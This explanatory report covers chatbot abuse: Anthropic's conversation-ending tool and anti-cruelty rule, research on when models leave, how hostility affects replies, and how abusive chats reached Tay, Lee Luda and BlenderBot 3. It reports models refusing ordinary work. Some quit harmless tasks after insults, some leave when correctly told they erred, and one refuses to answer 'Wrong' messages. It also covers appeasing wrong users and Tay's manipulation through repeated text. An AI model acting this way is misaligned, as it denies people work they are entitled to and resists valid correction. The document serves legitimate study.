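Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that the two models could end conversations in rare cases in the company's consumer chat apps. Anthropic called the feature an experiment and said it had developed it mainly for model welfare, which concerns whether AI models have interests that matter morally and what to do while this is uncertain.

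The model ends a chat by calling a "tool", a command that the chat software then carries out. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, summarise the instructions that came with this tool in July 2025. Together with the announcement, they give the following sequence for an abusive user:

1. Claude refuses or tries to redirect the conversation, several times.
2. If this fails and a productive exchange seems hopeless, Claude warns the user explicitly.
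3. If the abuse goes on, Claude calls the tool, and the user can no longer send messages in that conversation.
4. The user sees the notice "Claude has ended this chat", which Anthropic shows above buttons for starting a new chat and giving feedback.

Claude may also end a chat if the user asks, once the user confirms they understand that this is permanent. It is not supposed to leave anyone who might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The tool's instructions are broader and rule out leaving in any potential case of self-harm, mental health crisis or violence.

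A user loses very little when the model closes a chat. Their other conversations stay open, they can start a new one immediately, and they can continue the closed chat by editing an earlier message. Anthropic allowed this editing so that users would not lose long, valuable conversations, but it also lets an abusive user resume within seconds.

Anthropic based the conversation-ending feature on tests of Claude Opus 4 before its release. The model preferred not to engage with harmful tasks, showed a pattern of apparent distress with real users who wanted harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it could. It did these things mostly when users persisted with harmful requests or abuse after repeated refusals. Anthropic's examples are requests for sexual content involving minors and for help with large-scale violence, so the tests are better evidence of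 how the model reacts to appalling requests than to insults.

When Anthropic launched the feature that lets Claude end abusive conversations, a reporter for The Decoder tried to provoke Claude into using it, but Claude kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*). By October 2026, the feature applied to conversations on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026). Anthropic expects the vast majority of users never to notice it. Goa (2026) points out in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that the company has published no figures on how often Claude ends a chat, so outsiders can't check this.

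### The 2026 rule

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". This clause is the last in a list of nine kinds of cruel or psychologically harmful conduct. The other eight mostly concern harm to people, such as bullying and promoting eating disorders.

CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that Anthropic says the rule is only for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research are exempt. A programmer may swear at Claude Code for breaking a build, and a novelist may write a torture scene with Claude's help. Someone who spends every evening telling Claude that it is worthless, just to see what it writes, is probably breaking the rule.

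But that person might reply that they were testing the model. Tech Times UK notes that Anthropic sets no precise threshold for when repeated behaviour becomes cruelty. "Needless" is harder to judge than "sustained" because software can count insults but has to guess the user's purpose.

The new rule probably bans little that Anthropic's other rules don't already ban. The same policy prohibits unauthorised jailbreaking and "erotic chats", regardless of how cruel they are. Jailbreaks and sexual coercion made up most of the mistreatment in the audit by Zeng and colleagues, so the new rule mainly adds a ban on sustained insults and threats, which were rare.

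Anthropic's policy applies to anyone who sends input to its models, including customers of businesses that have built their own chatbots on Claude. Anthropic may respond to any suspected violation by warning users or by limiting, suspending or terminating their access. Ending the conversation is still the main response to cruelty to models on Claude.ai and Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*. Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the rule doesn't mention bans. The general terms permit them, but Anthropic has not confirmed that it would ban repeat offenders.

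Anthropic's rule against abuse may not protect a model with an assigned persona. If a bank's "Emma" chatbot runs on Claude, a customer who torments Emma for weeks breaks the rule, but Emma may be unable to leave the conversation unless the bank has built in a way to do so.

### Rules for other chatbots

Claude was not the first chatbot that could end a conversation. Ensign and colleagues describe two others, whose instructions users have published. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, also known as Sydney, had instructions to "disengage gracefully" from adversarial users. In an April 2023 version, its instructions were to end the conversation whenever it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension" with the user. Auren, a 2025 personal growth app that runs on Claude, lets the model block a user for as long as it chooses.

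| Chatbot | Grounds for leaving | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (2023) | Tension with the user, adversarial behaviour, or an alarm from an automatic filter | The conversation |
| Auren (2025) | The model's judgement; permanent blocks mostly follow abuse or serious breaches of the terms | All conversations, temporarily or permanently |
| Claude (2025) | Abuse or harmful requests that continue after several attempts at redirection, or the user's own request | That conversation only |

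Bing's users complained that it ended conversations too often. Ensign and colleagues think this was because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial output, not to protect the model. "Tension" is also too easy a criterion to meet, since a user who correctly insists that the chatbot has made a mistake creates tension. Claude's rule avoids that problem by requiring repeated attempts at redirection first. Auren's rule deters abuse more, because a blocked user can't open a new chat, but a mistaken block also does more harm to an innocent user.

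### How often do models leave?

Ensign and colleagues measured what models do when they can leave a conversation. They took real conversations between people and ChatGPT from two public collections and had three freely downloadable models write new replies to the users' messages. The models could leave in one of three ways, by calling a tool, by outputting a set phrase, or by answering a question, inserted after a reply, about whether they wanted to leave.

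The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the form of the exit. The researchers consider these rates overestimates for two reasons. The models were continuing transcripts written by another model, which made leaving up to four times as likely in a separate check. Also, 22% of one model's exits in response to the inserted question were mistakes. For example, a model that had just been translating might treat the question as more text to translate. Correcting for both problems gives an estimated range of 0.06% to 7%.

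To compare more models, the team compiled BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for freely downloadable ones. However, about 90% of the messages were harmful requests, and the set included no abusive users because it had no longer conversations. The team did identify "abusive user" as one of the situations in real conversations that a model had left. They list how models respond to such users as an open question and suggest studying it by having a second model play the abuser.

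The study suggests that leaving is more than another form of refusal. In up to 13% of the real conversations, a model left without refusing anything. Jailbreaks made models refuse less often but tended to make them leave more often. In one test, jailbroken models both answered the request and chose to leave in up to 34% of cases.

It is less clear that these exits express a preference. The instructions told the models that leaving would not actually affect the conversation, and the inserted question asked whether they had "felt disrespected, upset, uncomfortable", which may have suggested an answer. Models also left in quite different situations depending on which of the three forms of exit they were given. Ensign and colleagues reply that people's preferences also change with the wording of a question. That is true, but researchers can check people's answers against years of their behavior,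 and they don't yet have a similar record for interpreting a model's exits.

### Protecting the model

SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) says the rule might protect the machine, the person speaking to it, or everybody else. Protecting each would justify a different kind of limit.

The argument for protecting the machine doesn't require anyone to believe that it can suffer. It can be written as a comparison of expected benefit and cost, where a limit is worthwhile if

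p × q × h > c

Here *p* is the probability that abuse can harm the model at all, *q* is the probability that leaving would prevent that harm if it is possible, *h* is the size of the harm, and *c* is the burden on users. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain about the moral status of its models, so it doesn't know *p*, but it describes the exit as a low-cost measure, which means it has tried to keep *c* small.

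Estimates of *p* vary widely. Goa reports that Kyle Fish, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote the study of exits, put the probability of consciousness at 15% in 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6's estimate for itself is 15–20%. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and Pope Leo XIV have both rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. The model's own estimate is weak evidence, because the model learned to talk about consciousness from human writing and from its developer's training.

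The weaker part of the case for letting a model leave may be the assumption that leaving protects it. Even if Claude can be harmed, a user can immediately open another chat and abuse the same model again. Ensign and colleagues also mention a worry that the part of a model that can call the exit tool may not be the part that has needs. In Marks and colleagues' author-and-character account, for example, the character could close the conversation while any welfare belonged to the author, or the reverse. Developers who train models to be helpful may also suppress the signals that would otherwise lead a model to leave.

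The welfare argument therefore supports letting a model leave conversations if it does so rarely and the exit barely burdens users. It would be a much weaker reason for banning people. If *c* includes losing access to a tool that someone needs for work, we need much stronger evidence for *p* and *q*.

### Protecting the user's habits

The second reason is that people who are cruel to a chatbot may become crueller to other people. Cercas Curry and Rieser raised this concern in 2018, and UNESCO did in 2019.

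In Strait and colleagues' study, Twitter users who abused robots were also more abusive in their other tweets, which fits this worry. But all the tweets came from around the same time, so they can't show whether abusing robots had changed anyone.

Other evidence suggests that people keep their habits with machines somewhat separate from their habits with people. Participants in experiments by Tey and colleagues changed their manner depending on whether they believed they were addressing an AI or a person, which is consistent with rudeness to machines not carrying over to people. But those experiments covered only single encounters, and a habit might take months to form.

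Even if habits do carry over, closing the chat might not improve them. The user might reflect on what they did, or might phone the company and shout at a person instead. Bradesco's phone staff were already receiving such calls, and a bank that let its chatbot end abusive chats could increase their number.

A useful experiment would recruit people with a history of insulting chatbots and randomly give half of them a chatbot that ends abusive conversations. Later, everyone would deal with a human support agent who doesn't know which group they were in. If the people whose chatbot ended abusive conversations treated the agent better than the others did, the limit would have improved their habits. If they treated the agent worse, it would have moved the abuse to someone who certainly can be hurt.

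### Setting an example

A limit might also affect people who only witness it, which is the strongest reason for limits in shared settings. A child who hears a smart speaker stop responding to a parent's insults learns something about acceptable ways to talk, whether or not the insults affect the device itself.

The reason hardly applies to an ordinary chat on Claude.ai, because nobody else is watching. Only the published rule can set an example there, and the reaction to it has been mixed. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* mocked it on the day of the announcement, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) described a backlash. Bradesco's campaign met similar ridicule. A rule that people laugh at may still shift what they consider normal, but nobody has yet measured whether Anthropic's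 rule or Bradesco's campaign had that effect.

SmarterArticles lists future models among those who might benefit, because developers may train them on records of how people treated earlier models. Ending a conversation early would at least shorten such a record.

### What critics object to

The A.V. Club's main complaint is that the rule treats software as a person. Its writer compares swearing at Claude to swearing at a malfunctioning toaster. One reply is that a rule about conduct doesn't depend on whether the target has feelings. A café can ask a customer to stop screaming at the coffee machine without believing that the machine minds. But the café does this for its other customers, and nobody else is present in a private chat. Anthropic also explicitly introduced Claude's ability to leave a conversation as a welfare measure, so it can't rely entirely on this reply. It has to defend the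 claim that software might have interests, and it defends this only as a possibility.

A related objection is that limits mislead users about whether the chatbot is conscious. A notice that reads "Claude has ended this chat" suggests that Claude left because it had had enough, and most people who see it will never read Anthropic's statement of uncertainty. In the experiment with about 2,400 people, however, humanlike design did not make a chatbot seem detectably more conscious, though the experiment didn't include a chatbot that ended the conversation, which is far more striking than small talk. An operator who shares the concern could still let the model end chats but change the notice to something like "This chat has closed because of repeated abuse".

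Limits could do the most damage by cutting off people in distress. Claude's instructions forbid this, but that rule protects someone only if the model detects the crisis. People in crisis may be abusive, and a message such as "you're useless, everyone is useless, I'm done" could come from an angry customer or a suicidal one. Ensign and colleagues found that one model sometimes left conversations because of capital letters, talk of mental health, or even a discussion of writer's block. It also left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake, because it had lost confidence in its answers.

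That was a small model without Claude's instructions, so we can't infer from it how often Claude makes such errors. But its errors are a reason not to base the decision to leave only on the model's inclination. A person in distress can start a new chat immediately, which limits the damage, but having the chat ended may discourage them from trying. Ensign and colleagues propose a gentler design in which the model can decline to answer hostile messages but the conversation stays open, so it can respond when the user calms down. This would be safer than a closed chat for a person in crisis, if the model answers their next message.

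Some users also object to a company telling them how to talk to a product, and IBTimes UK lists user control among the disputed issues. The exemptions address most of this complaint because they allow nearly all the rudeness users show in practice. They don't help a user who wants to know in advance what isn't allowed.

### Does showing hurt deter abuse?

A persona such as "Emma" can set a limit by warning a user that she will close the chat because abuse is against the rules, or by telling him that his words are hurting her. Like any reply that mentions hurt feelings, the second approach may shame an ordinary user into stopping but risks rewarding a bully.

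In September 2026, a project called the AI Torture Chamber went viral for steering language models into strongly negative states and recording what they wrote, including "I'm broken". SmarterArticles reports that readers felt something and demanded that the project be shut down. Their reaction suggests that a hurt persona can move onlookers who had no wish to harm the model, but it isn't evidence about people who do. Anthropic's rule wouldn't have stopped the project, since the quoted model was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, running on someone's own computer.

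Some users may find it rewarding to make a model end the conversation. The Decoder's reporter tried to trigger the exit out of professional curiosity, and others will try for fun. Users who treat "Claude has ended this chat" as a trophy will want to earn it again, and a plain notice would reward them less than a tearful farewell.

Claude already warns users before it leaves, so Anthropic could easily test the wording by randomly varying whether the warning cites a rule or mentions hurt, and counting how many users stop. If 40% stopped after one warning and 50% after the other, about 385 warned users per version would be enough to detect the difference, by the formula used earlier to compare "Emma" and "Max". That is far fewer than the other proposed tests need, because everyone who gets a warning has already been abusive.

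The count should also include new chats over the following weeks. Mentioning hurt might make most people stop but encourage a few to return every night, and an average taken at the moment of the warning would miss those few. Until someone runs this test, an operator has good reason to let the persona cite the rule, because doing so gives a bully less to enjoy and makes no unverifiable claim about feelings.

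## What does hostility do to a model during a conversation?

If a user remains abusive, the model might return the insults (mirroring), give in to placate the user (appeasement) or make more mistakes. The effect on accuracy has the best experimental support, because researchers have asked models the same questions in different tones and marked the answers. But the effect is usually small, and rudeness sometimes improves the answers. The main evidence of mirroring comes from a model writing one person's lines in a quarrel, and there is little direct evidence of appeasement. Some models stop working on the task when a user abuses them, and a few write as if in distress when a user keeps rejecting their answers.

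### How earlier messages affect a reply

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on all the text before it. If C is the text the model has received, the probability of a reply made of the tokens w₁ to wₙ is

P(reply | C) = P(w₁ | C) × P(w₂ | C, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | C, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A model generates each reply from the system prompt, including any persona, and the conversation so far. An insult becomes part of that text, so it can affect every later reply. The model's own replies also become part of it, so an angry or despairing reply can lead to another. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change during the conversation.

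The effect of the insults normally ends when the user opens a new chat, because the model's context no longer contains them. It can continue if the chatbot stores text, for example through a memory feature that copies notes from old chats into new ones. The model itself changes only if a developer later trains it on the conversation.

### Does a model return insults?

In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) tested ChatGPT 4.0 on five real arguments over parking spaces, which bystanders or participants had filmed and posted on YouTube. They gave the model each turn of an argument along with everything said before it, asked for "the most plausible response" by a particular speaker, and compared the model's version with what that person had actually said.

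They scored the rudeness of each turn with a formula:

score = 2 × insulting phrases + rude words + 1 if the turn addresses "you" + an adjustment for length

Before the adjustment for length, "you fucking idiot" scores 5, and "idiot" scores 3 because it is both an insulting phrase and a rude word.

The people were ruder than ChatGPT by about half a point per turn, mainly because they swore more. ChatGPT used sarcasm and other indirect insults in 27% of its turns, compared with 9% of the human ones. When one man threatened another, for example, the real reply was an obscenity, while ChatGPT's was "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?"

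ChatGPT's lines became ruder as the arguments went on, and one was "I swear I'll key your fucking car". Rudeness rose by an average of 0.08 points per turn, or about 1.2 points over 15 turns, roughly one extra swear word. The rise is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.14 points per turn.

One objection is that the instruction invited insults. A polite answer would often have been a poor guess at what a furious driver would say next. In Marks and colleagues' terms, the model was writing the driver's character, not the Assistant's. The insults weren't aimed at ChatGPT or its user. At some points, ChatGPT's output even included a request for the researchers to confirm that the exercise was for academic research.

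Tantucci and Culpeper reply that they asked the model to respond to each turn, not to reproduce the conversation. They interpret the model's increasing rudeness as the memory of the argument gradually overriding its safety training. But people also tend to get ruder during such arguments, so the model may just have been matching the latest turn. Giving it the same late turn after a calm conversation would show how much the earlier abuse adds.

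Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* announced the study by claiming that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". The experiment doesn't support this, because the model had not been wronged and its weights didn't change. Desmarais's (2026) *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* more carefully says that AI can slip into abusive language when asked to respond in a heated argument.

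Other evidence that models copy hostility has similar limits. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replies often contained the same kind of toxic language as the prompt. But that observation comes from replies selected for being highly toxic, so it doesn't show how often a toxic prompt gets a civil reply. Tantucci and Culpeper also cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT 4.0 answered impolite prompts with less engagement rather than open rudeness.

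### How the persona changes the replies

The result from the parking disputes matters most for chatbots that play characters. If a chatbot's system prompt describes Max as a hot-headed taxi driver, its most plausible reply to an insult may be another insult.

A persona can also make a model more offensive without any provocation. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in chatgpt*, gave ChatGPT various personas and analysed more than half a million of its outputs. Assigning a persona such as the boxer Muhammad Ali made the output significantly more toxic, with increases of up to sixfold depending on the persona. The model also targeted some groups, including certain races, about three times as much as others whatever the persona, so the persona was not the only source of the toxicity.

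That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but the finding suggests how a persona could provoke hostility. If Max insults a user and the user swears back, a filter that checks only the user's messages will label the user abusive.

The persona also affects how safely a model behaves when someone bullies it. In simulated conversations with four freely downloadable models, Xu, Sanghi and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Bullying the Machine*, found that some personalities made unsafe replies more common, while describing the character as agreeable and conscientious made them rarer. This is slightly surprising, since an agreeable character might seem easier to push around. The study varied personality traits rather than names or genders, so it doesn't show whether "Emma" would behave more safely than "Max".

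### Do rude questions get worse answers?

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the wording was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite. The test had only 50 questions, so the gap amounts to two questions. When Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test for a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, the gap shrank to 0.4 percentage points.

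The longer paper also tested four models on 570 questions from 57 subjects, adding flattery and threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 points but slightly raised that of Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) then tested the same four models on 570 questions but told them to reason step by step before answering. The effect of threats changed direction in three of the four models.

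| Model | Effect of threats in the first test (percentage points) | Effect when told to reason step by step (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

Each figure compares a threat with neutral wording. Writing out the reasoning may have protected GPT-5-nano, but the two tests also used different threats and different neutral wording, so the cause is uncertain. The reversals are a good reason not to choose a tone based on one experiment.

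In the second test, accuracy varied by less than three points across all seven tones, but the length of the replies varied by up to 44%. Length matters to operators because they usually pay by the token. GPT-4o gave its shortest replies to rude questions, but the rude wording included "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", so the model may have been following an instruction to be brief rather than reacting to the rudeness.

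*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) gives somewhat stronger evidence that rudeness lowers accuracy. It compares very rude wording with neutral or very polite wording across models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families. Accuracy was lower with very rude wording in 27 of 36 comparisons and higher in five. Most of the differences were small, and Gemini's accuracy was fairly stable.

These experiments mostly tested single questions, but an abusive user may have been rude for some time. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) varied the earlier conversation as well as the current question. They gave five models 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, each once after a polite history, once after an impolite history and once with no history, and collected 22,500 replies. The rudeness was mild, as in "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain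 it anyway."

The study's headline result is that politeness improved replies by up to 11%. This seems to come from Llama 3 in English, which scored 0.639 after a polite history and 0.578 after an impolite one. Averaging the published scores of all five models gives a smaller improvement, about 6% in English and less than 1% in Hindi and Spanish. In Spanish, three of the five models scored higher after the impolite history.

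The scores are also an incomplete measure of quality. They average eight automatic metrics, such as readability, grammar and relevance to the earlier conversation. None measures factual accuracy, so a fluent but false reply could score well.

Overall, rude wording seems more likely to lower a model's accuracy than to raise it, but not by enough for most users to notice. Small, cheap models lost the most accuracy, and newer models may respond differently.

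### Placating the user or stopping work

An apology is appeasement if its purpose is to calm the user rather than fix the problem. Many of the apologies in the audit by Zeng and colleagues fit this description, but the audit didn't test whether hostility had caused them. Zeng and colleagues also cite research in which models trained on human preferences gave way to users who were wrong. That research concerns disagreement, so it doesn't show that adding an insult makes a model more likely to give way than polite disagreement alone.

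Researchers could ask a model questions it answers correctly and then reject each answer, politely in half the conversations and abusively in the rest. If the model abandoned more correct answers after the abuse, hostility would be causing it to appease users as well as make errors.

There is better evidence that abuse makes some models stop working on their tasks. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models harmless coding, planning, writing and factual tasks in English and Chinese. The simulated user began with a neutral request, became frustrated, insulted the model, and then personally abused it for two more turns. Each model went through 48 of these conversations. The table describes the models' replies to the fifth and final message.

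| Model | Quit for good | Stepped back but didn't quit | Did some work on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 79% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 92% |

"Quit for good" means the model said it would not continue and offered no way to resume. The two Claude models never quit for good. They always said they were still available, but they seldom did any work in the same reply. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 usually kept working, and in 75% of their replies they also objected to the user's tone.

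No model quit in the first three turns, and models quit at the fourth in only four of the 384 conversations. The researchers sent the fifth message anyway, and the model quit again in only one of those four. On the tasks used in both conditions, models quit in 11 of 96 conversations with an abusive user, but in only 1 of 64 where the user stayed frustrated without making personal insults. The two sets of messages also differed in other ways, so the insults may not explain the whole difference.

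The figures for work may make some models look less helpful than they were. The judges, three other language models, saw only the last message and the reply. If that message contained abuse but no new request, a model could reasonably wait for one. A typical reply from Gemini was "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", so it may have taken some of the abuse as a request to go away. Guey and colleagues also didn't code for apologies or returned insults, so their results don't measure how common appeasement or mirroring is.

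### Distress-like replies

Sometimes a model seems to lose its composure with a hostile user, which makes its reply harder to classify as mirroring or appeasement. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this: collapsing into self-criticism or despair, and becoming hostile towards the user. A model that calmly corrects its work or sets a boundary is doing neither.

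Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, studied distress-like replies from nine models. In most of their tests, they gave a model a number puzzle with no solution and repeatedly told it its answer was wrong. Another language model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10, where 10 meant a complete and incoherent breakdown.

After eight turns, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B contained strong frustration (a score of at least 5). The figure was below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed coherent but apologised for its "persistent and frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle".

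Hostility wasn't necessary to produce this. The user in the eight-turn test sent only neutral rejections, such as "No, that's not right. Try again." The researchers also tried aggressive, disappointed and sarcastic rejections in shorter conversations, but the main results don't isolate the effect of insults. The experiment is therefore better evidence about repeated failure than about abuse, although abusive users often reject answers too.

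The tendency seems to come mainly from post-training. The team gave several models the start of a reply, cut off before any frustration appeared, and let them continue it. Gemma expressed strong frustration in 6% of continuations after post-training, up from 2% before it. The Qwen and OLMo families did so in none after post-training.

A short round of preference training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies reduced Gemma's rate of strong frustration across all the tests from 35% to 0.3%. Its scores in mathematics and reasoning didn't fall. Signals of negative emotion inside the model also weakened, so the training apparently did more than teach it to hide frustration. Soligo and colleagues leave open whether the frustrated replies reflected internal states, role-play or patterns learned from human writing, and they don't claim that Gemma felt anything.

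The replies can still cause practical problems. In one conversation, Gemini Flash refused to go on and wrote that it would "not respond to 'Wrong' or 'Incorrect' messages". A user who was right about the error would then have to find another way to report it.

Adding encouraging lines to the user's messages lowered Gemma's average frustration in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored at least 5. Even the retrained model had trouble recovering once despairing text was in the conversation. When the team made it continue extremely frustrated replies, 38% of its continuations still scored at least 5. A user may do better to open a new chat and restate the problem than to keep encouraging the model, because the new chat won't contain the despairing text.

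## How do abusive conversations reach later training?

After a user leaves an abusive chat, the conversation may remain on the developer's servers, in a public dataset or on a web page. It can enter later training by five main routes.

| Route | Who decides | What they may filter | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot learns directly from users | The developer, who builds it that way, and then its users | Whatever automatic checks catch before the chatbot learns the text | What the chatbot says, but seldom which messages caused it |
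| The developer keeps chats and trains on them later | The developer, within its terms and the user's settings | Personal details, unsafe text, or everything from certain users | The terms, but rarely the filters |
| Ratings and reactions | Users supply them and the developer chooses which to count | Ratings that look careless or malicious | That the developer collects them, but rarely how much they count |
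| Public collections of chats | The publisher, then anyone who downloads the collection | Names and addresses before release, and anything else afterwards | The chats, but not everyone who trained on them |
| Web pages that quote or discuss chats | The person who posts, the website, and developers who gather web text | Spam, duplicates and sometimes toxic pages | The page, but rarely whether a model learned from it |

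A conversation can take more than one of these routes. For example, someone may opt out of having a developer train on their chats but then post one on a forum, where the developer's software collects it.

### Tay

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company had designed it to mimic a young, good-natured American woman. Microsoft wrote on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Users therefore knew that what they typed might change it, and some set out to make it post racist and sexist messages.

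Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. He wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse, but he did not say what the vulnerability was, so it is hard to tell how much Tay learned.

Some of Tay's worst posts required no learning, because users could tell it to "repeat after me" and it would post their sentence under its own name. Daum's *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* reports a post that was not a simple echo: when someone asked about the Holocaust, Tay answered "It was made up." That reply could have come from a line stored from another user, a change to the model itself, or text Microsoft had used before the launch. Asking a pre-launch copy of Tay the same question would have helped separate these explanations.

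Strait and colleagues call Tay's transformation a direct result of the abuse people aimed at it. That is clearly true of the sentences Tay repeated on command, but the evidence for the rest of the change is weaker. Much of the attack also consisted of people trying to get Tay to insult others, rather than hostility toward Tay itself.

Tay's persona may have made it a more tempting target, since praise for genocide is more shocking from a cheerful teenage girl than from a nameless program. But Microsoft didn't release a male or neutral version for comparison. Xiaoice, a similar chatbot Microsoft had already released in China, also had a young female persona and caused no comparable scandal. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the two chatbots as a sign that hostile users' behaviour depends on where a system is deployed.

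### Lee Luda

Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, is often described as a repeat of Tay. Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. A week later, a post on a male-dominated forum about sexualising Luda caused a public controversy, according to Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*. Users shared guides to making it a "sex slave", with screenshots of their conversations. Luda also told users that it hated lesbians and found them creepy. Scatter Lab suspended it after less than three weeks, by which time more than 750,000 people had used it.

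In The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021), Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said that Luda did not immediately learn from its conversations with users, although the article described it as having been "taught hate speech". Scatter Lab planned to train Luda on hostile messages later and apply the first results by the end of March 2021. It suspended Luda in January, so that training can't explain the replies people had already complained about.

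The findings of South Korea's privacy regulator suggest another source. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that Scatter Lab trained Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 users of its other apps. Some of them had uploaded chats with their partners to an app that estimated how affectionate the two were. The company then put 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a database, and Luda answered users by selecting one.

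If Luda worked this way, its hateful sentences probably came from private messages, not from the people who harassed it. The original writers may not have meant anything hateful. For example, a woman might have texted her boyfriend "I really hate them, they're creepy" about spiders. If Luda selected that message when a user asked about lesbians, it would read as homophobic.

Users could still influence Luda without training it. It selected replies to fit the conversation, so a leading question could prompt a particular kind of answer. According to Oh, it also retained details from earlier chats. The online guides to "training" Luda may only have explained which messages produced sexual replies.

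The regulator was investigating privacy, not the origin of the hateful replies. Searching the database for the offending sentences could have settled that question. But Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab had decided to destroy both the database and the model once the official investigations ended. According to 채 (2021) in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, the company said by August 2021 that it had erased them, so the search is probably no longer possible.

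Scatter Lab's filtering and disclosure were both poor. Before the launch, it had tested Luda for about six months with some 2,000 people and banned offensive keywords that came up in their chats. Kim later admitted that this list was insufficient for the 820,000 people he said had used the chatbot. The apps' users had accepted terms that mentioned "New Service Development", but the people they were messaging had not agreed to anything. The regulator considered the phrase too vague for users to expect that their messages would be used to build a chatbot, and fined the company 103.3 million won (about $93,000).

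Luda's case shows that a persona can determine which data a chatbot is built from. Scatter Lab wanted Luda to sound like a young woman, so it filled the reply database with young women's messages. The case can't show how much the persona increased the harassment, though. Kim claimed that an AI's assigned gender made no big difference, but the company had released the female version first, so he had no male version to compare it with.

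### BlenderBot 3

Meta released BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, with a plan for learning safely from hostile users. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that Meta would collect conversations and train new versions on them in large batches, rather than have the chatbot update itself as people talked to it. This gave Meta time to filter the conversations. Users had to accept terms that allowed Meta to publish selected chats, and they could untick a box to keep a conversation private.

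They could also give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A developer can also infer ratings from what people write next. Shuster and colleagues describe an earlier "self-feeding chatbot" that learned from whether users reacted well or badly. In such a system, "that's useless, you idiot" would count against the previous reply even if it was correct. Someone who insults every answer could therefore train the chatbot against its good answers.

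Ju and colleagues, also at Meta, tested ways to discount labels from "trolls", people who deliberately give misleading labels. They simulated groups in which half the users were trolls and each user labelled about ten sentences as safe or unsafe. They then trained a small classifier on 200 of these labels and measured its errors on sentences with correct labels.

Their best method first trained models on part of the data and used them to check the labels in the rest. If too many of one user's labels disagreed with the models, the method discarded everything from that user. It then removed individual labels that still looked wrong.

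| Simulated trolls | Errors without filtering | Errors with the best method | Errors if all troll data is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Give the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Call everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Call everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
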